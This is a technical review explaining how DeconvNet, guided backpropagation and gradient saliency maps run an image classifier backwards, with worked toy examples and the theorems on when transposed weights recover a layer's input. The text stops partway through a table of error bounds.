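# Does running a neural network backwards explain it? The theory and tests of deconvolution, guided backpropagation and related attribution methods

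## How a network is run backwards, layer by layer

Deconvolution, guided backpropagation and the gradient saliency map are methods for explaining a single response of a neural network, usually one that classifies images. Each method starts at one neuron or one output and carries a signal back through the layers to the pixels. The result has the same shape as the input image, so people view it as a picture and take the bright regions to be what the neuron responded to.

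Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced the deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, to probe trained classifiers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the ordinary gradient for a similar purpose and pointed out that the two computations are nearly identical. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, then combined them into guided backpropagation, which is still in use. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025), for example, applies it to heart recordings. Researchers disagree about whether the pictures these methods produce depend mainly on the chosen neuron, as is usually assumed, or largely redraw the photograph and would look much the same for any neuron.

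### The parts of an image classifier

A neuron in such a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight (a number set during training), adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce a single number. In the classifiers these methods are used on, the function is nearly always the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A neuron is active if its sum is positive; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0.

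Convolutional networks are built from several types of layer, described in *An Introduction to Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015). In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from only a small patch, and neurons at different positions share one set of weights, the filter. Sliding a filter across the image produces a feature map, a grid of the filter's responses at every position. A max-pooling layer shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The layers near the top are fully connected, meaning that every neuron takes input from the whole layer below, and the last of these layers gives one score per class. Zeiler and Fergus's network, for example, takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and its first layer slides 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels across the image in steps of two. Pooling over 3-by-3 windows then gives 96 maps of 55 by 55 values. Four more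 convolutional layers repeat similar operations, and the last passes 9,216 numbers to the fully connected layers.

The final class scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Feature Visualization* (2017) suggests thinking of a logit as the evidence for a class and of the probability as its likelihood given all the evidence. Explanations normally start from the logit, since a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan and colleagues gave this reason for using logits to generate images of a class, and they reported that using probabilities produced worse images.

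The gradient of a logit with respect to the image is a list of derivatives, one for each pixel and colour channel. If the derivative for some pixel is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing this gradient, applies the chain rule one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. Training uses backpropagation to adjust the weights. To explain an output, one keeps the weights fixed and follows the derivatives all the way back to the pixels.

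Simonyan and colleagues motivated this with a linear classifier, whose score for an image x is w·x + b, where the size of each weight in w measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. They made a grey-scale saliency map by taking the absolute values of the gradient and keeping the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel.

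### Attribution, reconstruction and synthesis

Discussions of reversed networks tend to run together three aims that call for different yardsticks.

Attribution scores each input feature, such as a pixel, by how much it accounts for a chosen output or neuron. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it more strictly as splitting one prediction into contributions from separate features. We use the broader sense here because the scores from a reversed network need not add up to the prediction.

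Reconstruction tries to recover an image from its representation in a whole layer, meaning the activations of all the layer's neurons, without singling out any one of them. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, search for a natural-looking image whose representation matches the given one. The aim is to find out what information the layer has kept and what it has discarded.

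Synthesis, or activation maximisation, makes a new image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to whole classes. They started from an all-zero image and adjusted the pixels step by step to increase the class score minus a penalty on the sum of the squared pixel values. The result depicts the class in general and is not tied to any particular photograph.

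These standards can conflict. A perfect reconstruction of a photograph of a dog with a ball would be the same picture whether it started from a dog neuron or a ball neuron, so it would be worthless as an attribution. Much of the later argument over DeconvNet and guided backpropagation is about this conflict.

The vocabulary adds to the confusion. Zeiler and Fergus describe reconstructing the activity in the layer beneath, but they interpret the result as the part of the image that caused an activation, which is an attribution. *Feature Visualization* notes that attribution has also been called "feature visualization", which now usually means synthesis. Mahendran and Vedaldi add that DeconvNet does not properly fit either reconstruction or synthesis, because it copies the positions of the pooling maxima from the forward pass and so uses information that the representation does not contain.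 "Gradient inversion" is an unrelated privacy attack, which *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes as reconstructing private training data from the gradients that participants exchange during shared training.

### Reversing the layers

A reversed pass needs a backward counterpart for every layer. For most layers the three methods use the same one.

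**Fully connected layers.** A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a matrix A, with one row of weights per neuron, and adds the biases. The reversed layer multiplies by the transpose, Aᵀ, whose columns are the rows of A. If a neuron's weight for an input is 0.7, a backward signal of 2 at that neuron contributes 1.4 to that input. An input that feeds several neurons receives the sum of their contributions. The reversed layer omits the biases because the derivative of a constant is zero. They affect the result only indirectly, by helping determine which neurons are active.

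**Convolutional layers.** A convolution is also multiplication by a matrix, one with many zeros. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a 3-by-3-pixel image and a 2-by-2 filter. The filter fits in four positions, so the matrix has four rows and nine columns, and its transpose takes four numbers back to nine. In practice no one needs to build the matrix, because convolving with each filter flipped vertically and horizontally gives the same result as multiplying by the transpose. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this step of DeconvNet is identical to the one in backpropagation.

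A transpose is not an inverse, however. Sliding the filter (1, −1) along the row of pixels (5, 3, 3) gives the responses 2 and 0. Sending those responses back through the transpose gives (2, −2, 0), which has the right length but the wrong values. It marks the edge between the first two pixels but does not recover their brightness. The accurate name for this operation is "transposed convolution", and *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) advises against "deconvolution" because in mathematics a deconvolution undoes a convolution.

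**Max pooling** keeps only the largest value in each window, and the others can't be recovered from the output. But the forward pass can record the position of each maximum, and Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. If a window holds the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the forward pass sends 0.9 upwards and the switch records the second position. On the way back, a signal of 5 goes to the second position and the other three get 0. Where windows overlap and one position holds the maximum in several of them, backpropagation adds the signals together. With switches, DeconvNet's backward step again matches the gradient. For comparison, Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tried a variant without switches that puts the signal at the centre of each window.

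Some older networks also have normalisation layers that rescale each activation relative to its neighbours. DeconvNet passes the backward signal through these layers unchanged, although computing the true gradient would change it. According to Mahendran and Vedaldi, the difference has little effect on the pictures.

The methods differ only at the **ReLU**. Let z be the ReLU's input in the forward pass and g the signal that reaches it from above in the backward pass. The mask 1[z > 0] is 1 if the neuron was active and 0 otherwise. The table gives each rule and its result for g = 2 and g = −2.

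| Method | Signal passed down | Active, g = 2 | Active, g = −2 | Inactive, g = 2 | Inactive, g = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | g · 1[z > 0] | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | max(g, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | max(g, 0) · 1[z > 0] | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient rule follows from calculus, because a ReLU has slope 1 where the neuron is active and slope 0 where it is not. For DeconvNet, Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that because feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either, so they applied a ReLU to the backward signal. Springenberg and colleagues combined the two rules in guided backpropagation. They blocked negative signals because these come from neurons that lower the activation under study. They also say that neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

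Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, call the mask from the forward pass the "forward ReLU" and the removal of negative signals the "backward ReLU". The gradient uses only the forward ReLU, DeconvNet uses only the backward ReLU, and guided backpropagation uses both. Mahendran and Vedaldi also include the case that uses neither. They combine these four ways to reverse a ReLU with two ways to reverse pooling, which gives eight reversed networks. Of these, only the gradient can be immediately interpreted as the derivative of the forward network.

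They call the gradient "SaliNet" and guided backpropagation "DeSaliNet". Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) remark in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that the pair had reinvented guided backpropagation. Implementations also vary. Arras and colleagues tried changing the rule at every ReLU and changing it only at those in the convolutional layers, so two studies of "guided backpropagation" may not have run exactly the same computation.

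### The two arguments of a reversed pass

Put the layers together and the whole procedure fits on a line. Take a network with three weight matrices A₁, A₂ and A₃, a ReLU after each of the first two, and no pooling. Let D₁ and D₂ be the masks, written as matrices with ones and zeros on the diagonal, and let [v]₊ stand for the vector v with its negative entries replaced by zero. Let u be the vector that goes in at the top. Then the three pictures are

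- gradient: A₁ᵀ D₁ A₂ᵀ D₂ A₃ᵀ u
- DeconvNet: A₁ᵀ [A₂ᵀ [A₃ᵀ u]₊]₊
- guided backpropagation: A₁ᵀ D₁ [A₂ᵀ D₂ [A₃ᵀ u]₊]₊

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) derives the derivative of a ReLU network as a product of weight matrices and masks, and the first line is the transpose of that product. With max pooling, the switches add more matrices of ones and zeros to all three lines.

The selector u is a vector with a 1 in the position of the neuron under study and 0 everywhere else. Zeiler and Fergus use the neuron's actual activation instead of 1. This doesn't change how the result looks, because in all three methods doubling the selector doubles every pixel score.

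Everything else that varies from one image to the next is in the switches and masks, which Mahendran and Vedaldi call bottleneck information. With the trained weights fixed, a reversed pass is therefore a function of the selector u and the record r of switches and masks. The record is much smaller than the image. A mask holds one yes or no per neuron and a switch holds a position within a window, so neither stores how strong any activation was. Linear and convolutional layers add nothing to r, since their transposes are the same for every image.

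A picture can look relevant to a neuron because of either argument. The selector u specifies the neuron directly. The record r can also carry information about the neuron, because researchers often choose an image that strongly excites it. If a DeconvNet picture made from a dog photograph that strongly excites neuron 17 shows a dog's face, the face could come from either u or r. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw that one can separate the two by holding r fixed and changing u. If the picture changes meaningfully when a different neuron is selected, the method has neuron selectivity; if it hardly changes, the picture comes from r. For output neurons that stand for classes, neuron selectivity is usually called class sensitivity.

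With r fixed, the gradient is linear in the selector u, so the picture for the difference between two outputs equals the difference between their pictures. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation lack this property because their backward ReLU treats positive and negative signals differently.

At a given input, with the masks and switches held fixed, a ReLU network multiplies the input by a matrix W(x), apart from the contribution of the biases. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, call W(x)ᵀu the pullback of the selector. The pullback equals the gradient in networks built from linear layers, ReLU and max pooling, but the two differ in newer architectures with smooth activation functions, layer normalisation or attention. The SiLU function, for example, multiplies z by a gate σ(z) that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At z = 1, the pullback multiplies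 the backward signal by the gate's value, about 0.73. The gradient multiplies it by about 0.93, because it also includes the change in the gate as z grows.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs can illustrate all of this. The hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). For the input (2, 1), their values are 1, 0 and 3, so the first and third are active and the mask is (1, 0, 1). Output A weights the hidden neurons by (4, 2, −1), so its value is 4 − 3 = 1. Output B weights them by (1, −1, −2), so its value is 1 − 6 = −5.

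To explain A, we set the selector to 1 for A and 0 for B. Multiplying it by the transpose of the output layer's weights gives the signal (4, 2, −1) at the hidden neurons. The gradient rule removes the 2, because the second neuron was inactive, and leaves (4, 0, −1). The transpose of the first layer's weights then sends 4 times (1, −1) and −1 times (1, 1) to the inputs, for a total of (3, −5). At the hidden neurons, DeconvNet instead removes the −1 and keeps the 2, which leaves (4, 2, 0), while guided backpropagation removes both and leaves (4, 0, 0).

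| Method | Signal below the ReLUs, A | Result for A | Signal below the ReLUs, B | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (4, 0, −1) | (3, −5) | (1, 0, −2) | (−1, −3) |
| DeconvNet | (4, 2, 0) | (2, −2) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (4, 0, 0) | (4, −4) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1) |

To display scores as a picture, software rescales them to the available range of brightness, which discards their overall size. After rescaling, DeconvNet gives (1, −1) for both A and B, and so does guided backpropagation. Each method therefore produces the same picture for both outputs, even though they behave quite differently. The rescaled gradients still differ, at (0.6, −1) for A and (−0.33, −1) for B.

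The gradient also correctly predicts what happens when the input changes. When x₁ rises from 2 to 2.1, B falls from −5 to −5.1, which matches the gradient's score of −1 for x₁. Both other methods give x₁ a positive score for B because they discard the third hidden neuron, which enters B with a weight of −2 and outweighs the first. That neuron also counts against A, so the backward ReLU removes it from both explanations. The two remaining neurons have weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which lie along a single line.

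Linearity fails here too. For the difference A − B, guided backpropagation returns (4, −2), but subtracting its picture of B from its picture of A gives (3, −3). The gradient gives (4, −2) either way.

None of these results resembles the input (2, 1), and none needs to, because the aim is attribution. A reconstruction would start from the activations of all the hidden neurons instead of a selector. Passing those activations, (1, 0, 3), through the transpose of the first layer gives (4, 2), exactly twice the input. The result is an exact multiple because the weight vectors of the two active neurons are perpendicular and equally long, but it still suggests that transposed weights can reconstruct an input well.

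If the input changes to (1, 2), the second hidden neuron becomes active and the first inactive. The gradient for A becomes (−3, 1). Guided backpropagation gives (−2, 2) for A and a blank picture for B, since every active neuron lowers B's score. DeconvNet's results do not change. Its rule ignores the masks, and this network has no max pooling, so the picture cannot depend on the input. Springenberg and colleagues, whose network also had no pooling, used this to show, without choosing an image, the patterns that early layers had learned. They found that it did not give recognisable structure for higher layers.

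The coincidence between A and B depends on the weights. If we add an output C that takes the hidden neurons with weights (1, 0, 1) and use the earlier input (2, 1), no negative signal arises at the ReLUs, so the backward ReLU removes nothing and all three methods return the correct gradient, (2, 0).

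## The case that a reversed network shows what caused an activation

According to Zeiler and Fergus, a DeconvNet picture shows "what input pattern originally caused a given activation". They took the method from an earlier model developed by their group. The description was close to literally true of that model, because it built the image from its activations.

### Images built from feature maps

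Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *Deconvolutional Networks*, proposed a model that runs in the opposite direction to a classifier. It starts from feature maps and generates an image by convolving each map with a filter and adding up the results. For a grey-scale image y, with feature maps z₁, …, z_K and filters f₁, …, f_K, this means

y ≈ z₁ ∗ f₁ + … + z_K ∗ f_K.

Many different sets of maps produce the same image, so the model prefers sparse ones, in which most entries are zero. In the usual version, the best maps are those that minimise

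(λ/2) ‖z₁ ∗ f₁ + … + z_K ∗ f_K − y‖² + |z₁| + … + |z_K|.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The others sum the absolute values of the maps' entries, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. Training uses no class labels and alternates between adjusting each image's maps and adjusting the filters, which all images share.

The model has no encoder to compute feature maps from an image in a quick forward pass. Finding the maps for a new image requires solving the minimisation problem, a step known as inference. The weight inference gives a feature depends on how well other features can reproduce the same part of the image. Take an image of two pixels, (2, 2), and three patterns, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first pattern with weight 2 reproduces the image with a sparsity penalty of 2. The other two together also reproduce it, but each needs a weight of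 2, so the penalty is 4. Inference therefore uses only the first pattern, with a weight slightly below 2 because of the penalty, and sets the other weights to zero. A forward layer with the same three patterns as its filters would compute the weighted sums 4, 2 and 2, so all three neurons would be active.

Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, added max pooling and switches, and stacked four layers. They fitted every layer to the image, whereas earlier models had fitted each layer only to the one beneath. To infer the maps, they reconstructed the image from the current maps, compared it with the real one, sent the error up through the layers, corrected the maps, set small entries to zero and updated the switches. They repeated these steps ten times per layer for each image.

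With the switches fixed, the path from a layer down to the pixels is linear, so the reconstruction from a whole layer is the sum of the reconstructions from its individual activations. Setting all activations but one to zero and projecting the remaining one down to the pixels gives that activation's share of the reconstructed image. For a photograph of a woman, one strong activation in the fourth layer reconstructed her left eye, mouth and left shoulder, and another reconstructed mainly her hair. All the activations together reproduced the photograph sharply.

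Even in this model, the picture depended on the switches as well as the neuron. Activations from the same fourth-layer map gave quite different pictures for photographs of faces, cougars, a sunflower and a schooner, because each photograph had its own switches. When Zeiler and colleagues tried reconstructing without the right switches, spreading each value over its pooling window blurred the image, and putting it in the centre of the window made edges jitter. This dependence is not a flaw in a model of images, where the switches are part of the description of the image, but it matters more when someone reads the picture as a description of a neuron.

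### From a model to a probe

Zeiler (2014), in *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, explains why the group moved on from its earlier model. That model learned without labels and had trouble matching the best classifiers. Adding a classification term to the objective made it unstable, and repeated inference was too slow for millions of images. Zeiler and Fergus turned to an ordinary convolutional classifier and kept only the old model's downward path, which they used to probe an already trained network.

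Dropping inference removed the reason to regard a projection as one activation's share of the image. A classifier computes its activations in a single forward pass, without competition between features. Its filters were trained to separate classes, and no step compares a reconstruction with the image and corrects the difference. In the two-pixel example, the forward layer's three activations project down to (4, 4), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which add up to (6, 6) instead of (2, 2). The pattern (1, 0) now gets its own projection, although inference had set its activation to zero. In a deeper network, the projections of single activations don't even add up to the projection of the whole layer, because the backward ReLU is not linear. Zeiler and Fergus wrote in 2013 that the transposed filters "invert" the convolution, but changed this to "approximately invert" in the version of the paper they published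 in 2014.

Zeiler and Fergus ran the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, through their classifier and picked out the nine strongest activations of a feature map. For each activation, they set all others in the layer to zero and ran the reversed pass down to the pixels, using the switches from the image that produced it. They printed the nine resulting pictures beside the image patches they came from.

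DeconvNet rectifies the backward signal on the grounds that feature maps after a ReLU are never negative. That argument belongs to the older model, and it would be sound if the signal estimated all the activity in the layer beneath. But a signal that starts from one neuron mostly reflects the weights that connect lower neurons to it, so a negative value indicates that activity at that point inhibits the neuron. Rectification discards this information. It also enforces only part of what the forward pass implies, because DeconvNet may still assign a positive value to a neuron whose output was exactly 0.

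A footnote in the 2014 version suggests that Zeiler and Fergus chose their rule partly for how the pictures looked. They had also tried the mask from the forward pass, which is the gradient's rule, and found the pictures "significantly less clear". Clarity is a reason to prefer DeconvNet only if a neuron's true dependence on the pixels would look clear to a person, and they did not show that it would.

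### What the pictures seemed to show

If the pictures show what caused the activations, they show that higher layers responded to more complex patterns. The second layer responded to corners and other combinations of edges and colours, and the third to text and to textures such as mesh patterns. The fourth layer was more specific to classes, responding to features such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. The fifth responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. Zeiler and Fergus also tracked the pictures during training. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, and the upper layers only after 40 to 50.

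Zeiler and Fergus used the pictures to find problems in AlexNet, the network by Krizhevsky and colleagues that had set a record on ImageNet in 2012. Its first-layer filters covered very high and very low spatial frequencies but little in between. The pictures of its second layer contained aliasing, false patterns that appear when an image is sampled too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the first layer's stride, the distance the filter moves between positions. They reduced the stride from 4 pixels to 2 and the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7.

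| Network | Correct class not ranked first | Correct class not in top five |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as retrained by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| With the new first layers | 38.4% | 16.5% |

This is good evidence that the pictures can be useful, but weaker evidence that they show causes. First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so anyone can look at them without a reversed pass. The table also does not separate the effects of the two changes. Aliasing is a fault of a whole layer, so one can spot it in the pictures even if no single picture correctly shows what activated its neuron.

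Zeiler and Fergus ran a more direct check that did not use the reversed network. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the total activity of the strongest fifth-layer feature map for each position of the square. Activity fell sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the DeconvNet picture, such as the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian. They concluded that this validated their other DeconvNet pictures too. The experiment also showed that the cause of an activation can differ from the cause of a classification. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel.

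The published check used three photographs, and its grey square can confirm only the rough location of what caused the activation. Some agreement between the square and the reversed pass is also guaranteed, because the reversed pass can reach only pixels that feed the neuron. The check cannot show whether the detail inside the region is specific to this neuron or would appear for any neuron that receives input from the same place.

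### Networks without max pooling

Springenberg and colleagues encountered the limits of DeconvNet when they built a classifier with no max pooling. Their network shrinks its feature maps with stride-2 convolutions instead. On ImageNet, it ranked the wrong class first for 41.2% of images, which is close to AlexNet's error rate, and it had less than a sixth as many parameters as AlexNet.

They attribute DeconvNet's failure in the higher layers of this network to invariance. A neuron in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, which a reversed pass can draw without information from a particular image. A neuron in a high layer responds to many different-looking inputs, so the reversed pass needs information from a particular image to determine what to draw. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the switches provided that information. They also partly compensated for the missing ReLU masks. When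 a pooling window contains any active neurons, its maximum is one of them, so unpooling sends the signal to a neuron that was active.

A network without pooling has no switches, so guided backpropagation uses the ReLU masks instead. Springenberg and colleagues kept DeconvNet's removal of negative signals, but they did so to leave only the neurons that support the activation under study, and no longer appealed to what a valid reconstruction looks like. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) expressed the same idea sympathetically in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describing DeconvNet as reversing the path of excitatory stimuli to find the pixels responsible.

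This reason is clearer than the original one, but it fails when an input raises the activation by suppressing a neuron that lowers it. Suppose a hidden neuron computes h = ReLU(3 − x) and the neuron under study has the value 5 − h. At x = 1, the hidden neuron is at 2 and the neuron under study is at 3. Raising x to 2 lowers the hidden neuron to 1 and raises the neuron under study to 4, so x supports the activation, and the gradient gives it a score of 1. Guided backpropagation gives x a score of 0, because the signal at the hidden neuron is −1 and the rule, which blocks negative signals at every layer, stops it before it reaches x.

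To compare the methods, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the strides in their trained network with 2-by-2 max pooling, which provided switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while DeconvNet failed completely without them. Since adding pooling after training might have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, they repeated the comparison on a network trained with max pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures.

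They described its reconstructions as "significantly more accurate", but they compared only how sharp a few pictures looked. Grün and colleagues also relied on sharpness. They applied guided backpropagation to two photographs in four networks and observed that networks with lower error rates gave sharper pictures. They took this as a sign that visualisation can help explain a network's performance. But the networks also differed in depth and design, and either could change a picture's sharpness regardless of what the network had learned.

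### Images already selected for the neuron

The argument has a gap because the images were chosen for strongly exciting the feature map. If the nine images that excite it most all show dogs' faces, even a plain edge detector, which uses nothing from the network, will turn them into nine pictures of dogs' faces. Viewers would conclude that the feature map detects dogs' faces, and they might be right, but their evidence would come from how the images were chosen. Mahendran and Vedaldi made this point, noting that the image is already representative of the neuron before the reversed pass begins.

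Some of the group's own observations show how much of the picture comes from the input image. When Zeiler and Fergus followed a feature map through training, its picture sometimes changed abruptly, which they attributed to a different image now activating the map most strongly. In an earlier test on a trained classifier, Zeiler replaced the pooling locations from the forward pass with locations drawn uniformly at random. The picture lost almost all its structure, especially when the random locations were in the lower layers.

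The search also limits what the pictures can show. Zeiler and Fergus used each feature's nine strongest activations, although Zeiler noted in work on handwritten digits that the strongest activations are only exemplars, and that sampling from all of a feature's activations gives a less biased view of what excites it.

Defenders can reply that the method was always meant to include the search. The search finds images that excite the neuron, and the reversed pass then marks the parts of those images most responsible for the activation. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe the procedure this way. Zeiler and Fergus had already said that a picture resembles a small piece of the original image because the switches come from that image. They claimed that the reversed pass weights the structures in that piece by their contribution to the activation, which cropping the photograph cannot do. On this reading,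 the picture's dependence on the image is not a flaw, because the method was meant to show what the neuron responded to in that image.

Their best example is a fifth-layer feature map whose nine patches seem to have little in common. The DeconvNet pictures emphasise the grass in the background and leave out the objects in front. Here the pictures do appear to add something to the patches, because someone who saw only the patches would probably have looked at the objects.

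But this reply succeeds only if the emphasis on grass comes from the selected neuron. Zeiler and Fergus could have tested this by selecting a different neuron and sending its signal down through the same nine patches, but they did not. If the grass had stood out again, the switches would have produced the emphasis. Mahendran and Vedaldi later made this kind of comparison on other images, and the pictures barely changed from one neuron to another, particularly in deep layers.

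## Theorems on when transposed weights recover a layer's input

Unlike the model that DeconvNet came from, a classifier has no step that checks whether its transposed weights lead back to the image. The strongest mathematical support for running a network backwards on its own weights comes from two papers, which prove that under certain conditions one pass forward and one pass back still approximately recover a layer's input. *Why Are Deep Nets Reversible* (Arora, Liang and Ma, 2015) covers fully connected layers, and *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) covers convolutional layers and pooling.

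### Weights that behave like random numbers

Arora and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the weights of trained networks are "random-like", meaning that the weight matrix as a whole has the statistical properties of a matrix of independent random numbers, not that training leaves the weights random. In such a matrix, the weight vectors of different neurons are nearly perpendicular, because multiplying two of them entry by entry gives positive and negative products that mostly cancel when added.

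They write the forward layer as h = ReLU(Wᵀx + b), so W is the matrix that the reversed pass uses. The input x has n entries and h has m. Many inputs can produce the same h, so they do not try to recover the original x. Instead, they define a way to generate an input from h, and they prove that the forward layer turns this generated input back into roughly the same h. The generator is

x = ReLU(αWh), followed by dropout,

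where α is a scaling constant and dropout sets entries of x to zero at random, keeping each with probability ρ. Apart from the scaling and the dropout, this is DeconvNet's rule.

The argument is easiest to follow without the ReLU and the dropout. Generating x = Wh and multiplying by Wᵀ gives, for neuron i,

ĥᵢ = Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ² hᵢ + Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ Σₗ≠ᵢ Wⱼₗ hₗ.

The first sum is the signal. Its squares are never negative, so with weights of variance 1 it grows to about n·hᵢ. The second sum is noise from the other neurons, and it grows only like √(nm) because its terms have random signs and partly cancel. Dividing by n gives hᵢ plus an error of order √(m/n). With 10,000 inputs and 100 neurons that all have the value 1, the signal is about 10,000 and the noise about 1,000, an error of 10%. With 10,000 neurons and still 10,000 inputs, the noise would be as large as the signal. The linear version therefore works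 only if every layer is much smaller than the one below it, which Arora and colleagues consider unrealistic.

The ReLU helps because it can remove noise. If only a few neurons in h are active, most of the recovered values should be exactly zero, and a negative bias followed by a ReLU can set them to zero. For example, if two neurons have weight vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1), and only the first is active, with value 1, the generated input is (1, 1, 1, 1). Applying the forward weights and dividing by four gives (1, 0.5), where the 0.5 is noise. Subtracting 0.5 from both values and applying the ReLU gives (0.5, 0), which returns the inactive neuron to zero but leaves the active one too low.

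For the theorem, Arora and colleagues assume independent Gaussian weights and an h with at most k non-zero entries, none of them negative and none much larger than the rest. Let t = ρn be the expected number of entries that dropout keeps, and suppose that k < t < k². Then for almost every draw of the weights there is a bias b such that, with high probability,

‖ReLU(Wᵀx + b) − h‖² ≤ Õ(k/t) · ‖h‖².

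The symbol Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. Without them, if k is 100 and t is 5,000, then k/t is 0.02 and the error is about 14% of the length of h.

The proof first shows that every recovered value is within δ‖h‖ of the true one, where δ is of order 1/√t. Adding a bias of −δ‖h‖ then makes every value that should be zero either zero or negative, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The values that should be positive are off by at most 2δ‖h‖. There are at most k of them, so the total squared error is at most 4kδ²‖h‖², which is of order (k/t)‖h‖². Without the bias and the ReLU, the small errors on all the inactive neurons could add up to more than h.

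Because the theorem assumes so little about h, the input generated for one layer can serve as the h of the layer below. But the proofs soon get harder as layers are added. For two layers, Arora and colleagues bound only the expected squared error of each neuron, and the result holds for 90% of weight draws. Their proof for three layers requires a much sparser top layer. They have no proof for deeper networks, though in their experiments the forward pass still recovered h through six layers.

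They also checked the hypothesis on AlexNet. In its second fully connected layer, a Gaussian curve fits the weights, the biases are nearly constant, and the singular values (the amounts by which a matrix stretches different directions) are distributed much like those of a random matrix. These results support the hypothesis, but they don't show how the weights relate to the activations that photographs produce. Shuffling the weights, for example, would leave their histogram unchanged. That relationship matters because the proof requires weights that are independent of h, and a trained network uses its weights to compute h. The checks also cover only fully connected layers, while most DeconvNet pictures come from convolutional ones.

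The theorem concerns recovering h from an input generated from h. The same h generates many different inputs, depending on which entries dropout removes, and the forward layer maps nearly all of them back to roughly h. Arora and colleagues prove that this remains true if one deletes another half of the entries at random. Recovering a photograph would require going from x to h and back to x. When they did this with a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, the generated images were noisy versions of the originals.

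### A convolutional layer as one step of a search

Gilbert and colleagues prove a result about the original input using compressive sensing, the theory of recovering a signal with few non-zero entries from a limited number of measurements. They assume that the input has the form x = Wᵀz, where the rows of W are the layer's filters at every position and z is a sparse code that uses each filter at no more than one position.

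One standard way to find z is an algorithm called iterative hard thresholding. It starts with an estimate of zero and repeats three steps:

1. Multiply the unexplained part of x by W and add the result to the estimate.
2. Keep the largest entry for each filter and set the others to zero.
3. Subtract the reconstruction, Wᵀ times the estimate, from x to find the part that is still unexplained.

In the first round, all of x is unexplained, so step 1 computes Wx, which is a convolution. Step 2 is max pooling, except that each maximum stays in its original position. A convolutional layer with pooling therefore performs only the first round of the search. The older model of Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus ran ten rounds of a similar procedure for each layer. The theorem is in effect about how much a classifier loses by stopping after one round.

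Gilbert and colleagues deal with the ReLU by assuming that filters come in pairs with opposite signs, a pattern that others had observed in trained networks. For example, the perpendicular filters (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) respond to the input (3, −2) with 0.2 and −3.6. A ReLU would discard the negative response, but that filter's opposite, (0.8, −0.6), responds with 3.6. Multiplying the positive responses, 0.2 and 3.6, by their filters and adding the results recovers the input exactly.

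Real filters are not all perpendicular, so the theorem needs a weaker condition, the restricted isometry property. In plain words, Wᵀ must nearly preserve the length of every vector that has the right pattern of zeros:

(1 − δₖ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wᵀz‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖z‖².

If δₖ is 0.05, the squared length changes by at most 5%. A second constant, δ₂ₖ, is the corresponding limit for combinations of two sparse codes and is at least as large as δₖ. It matters because the error in an estimated code is the difference between two codes. If δ₂ₖ is small, different codes cannot produce nearly the same input. Given this condition, one forward step and one multiplication by the transpose return an x̂ with

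‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ 5δ₂ₖ/(1 − δₖ) · √((1 + δ₂ₖ)/(1 − δ₂ₖ)).

The bound rises quickly, as the following values show for the case where the two constants are equal.

| δₖ = δ₂ₖ | Largest possible relative error |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 |
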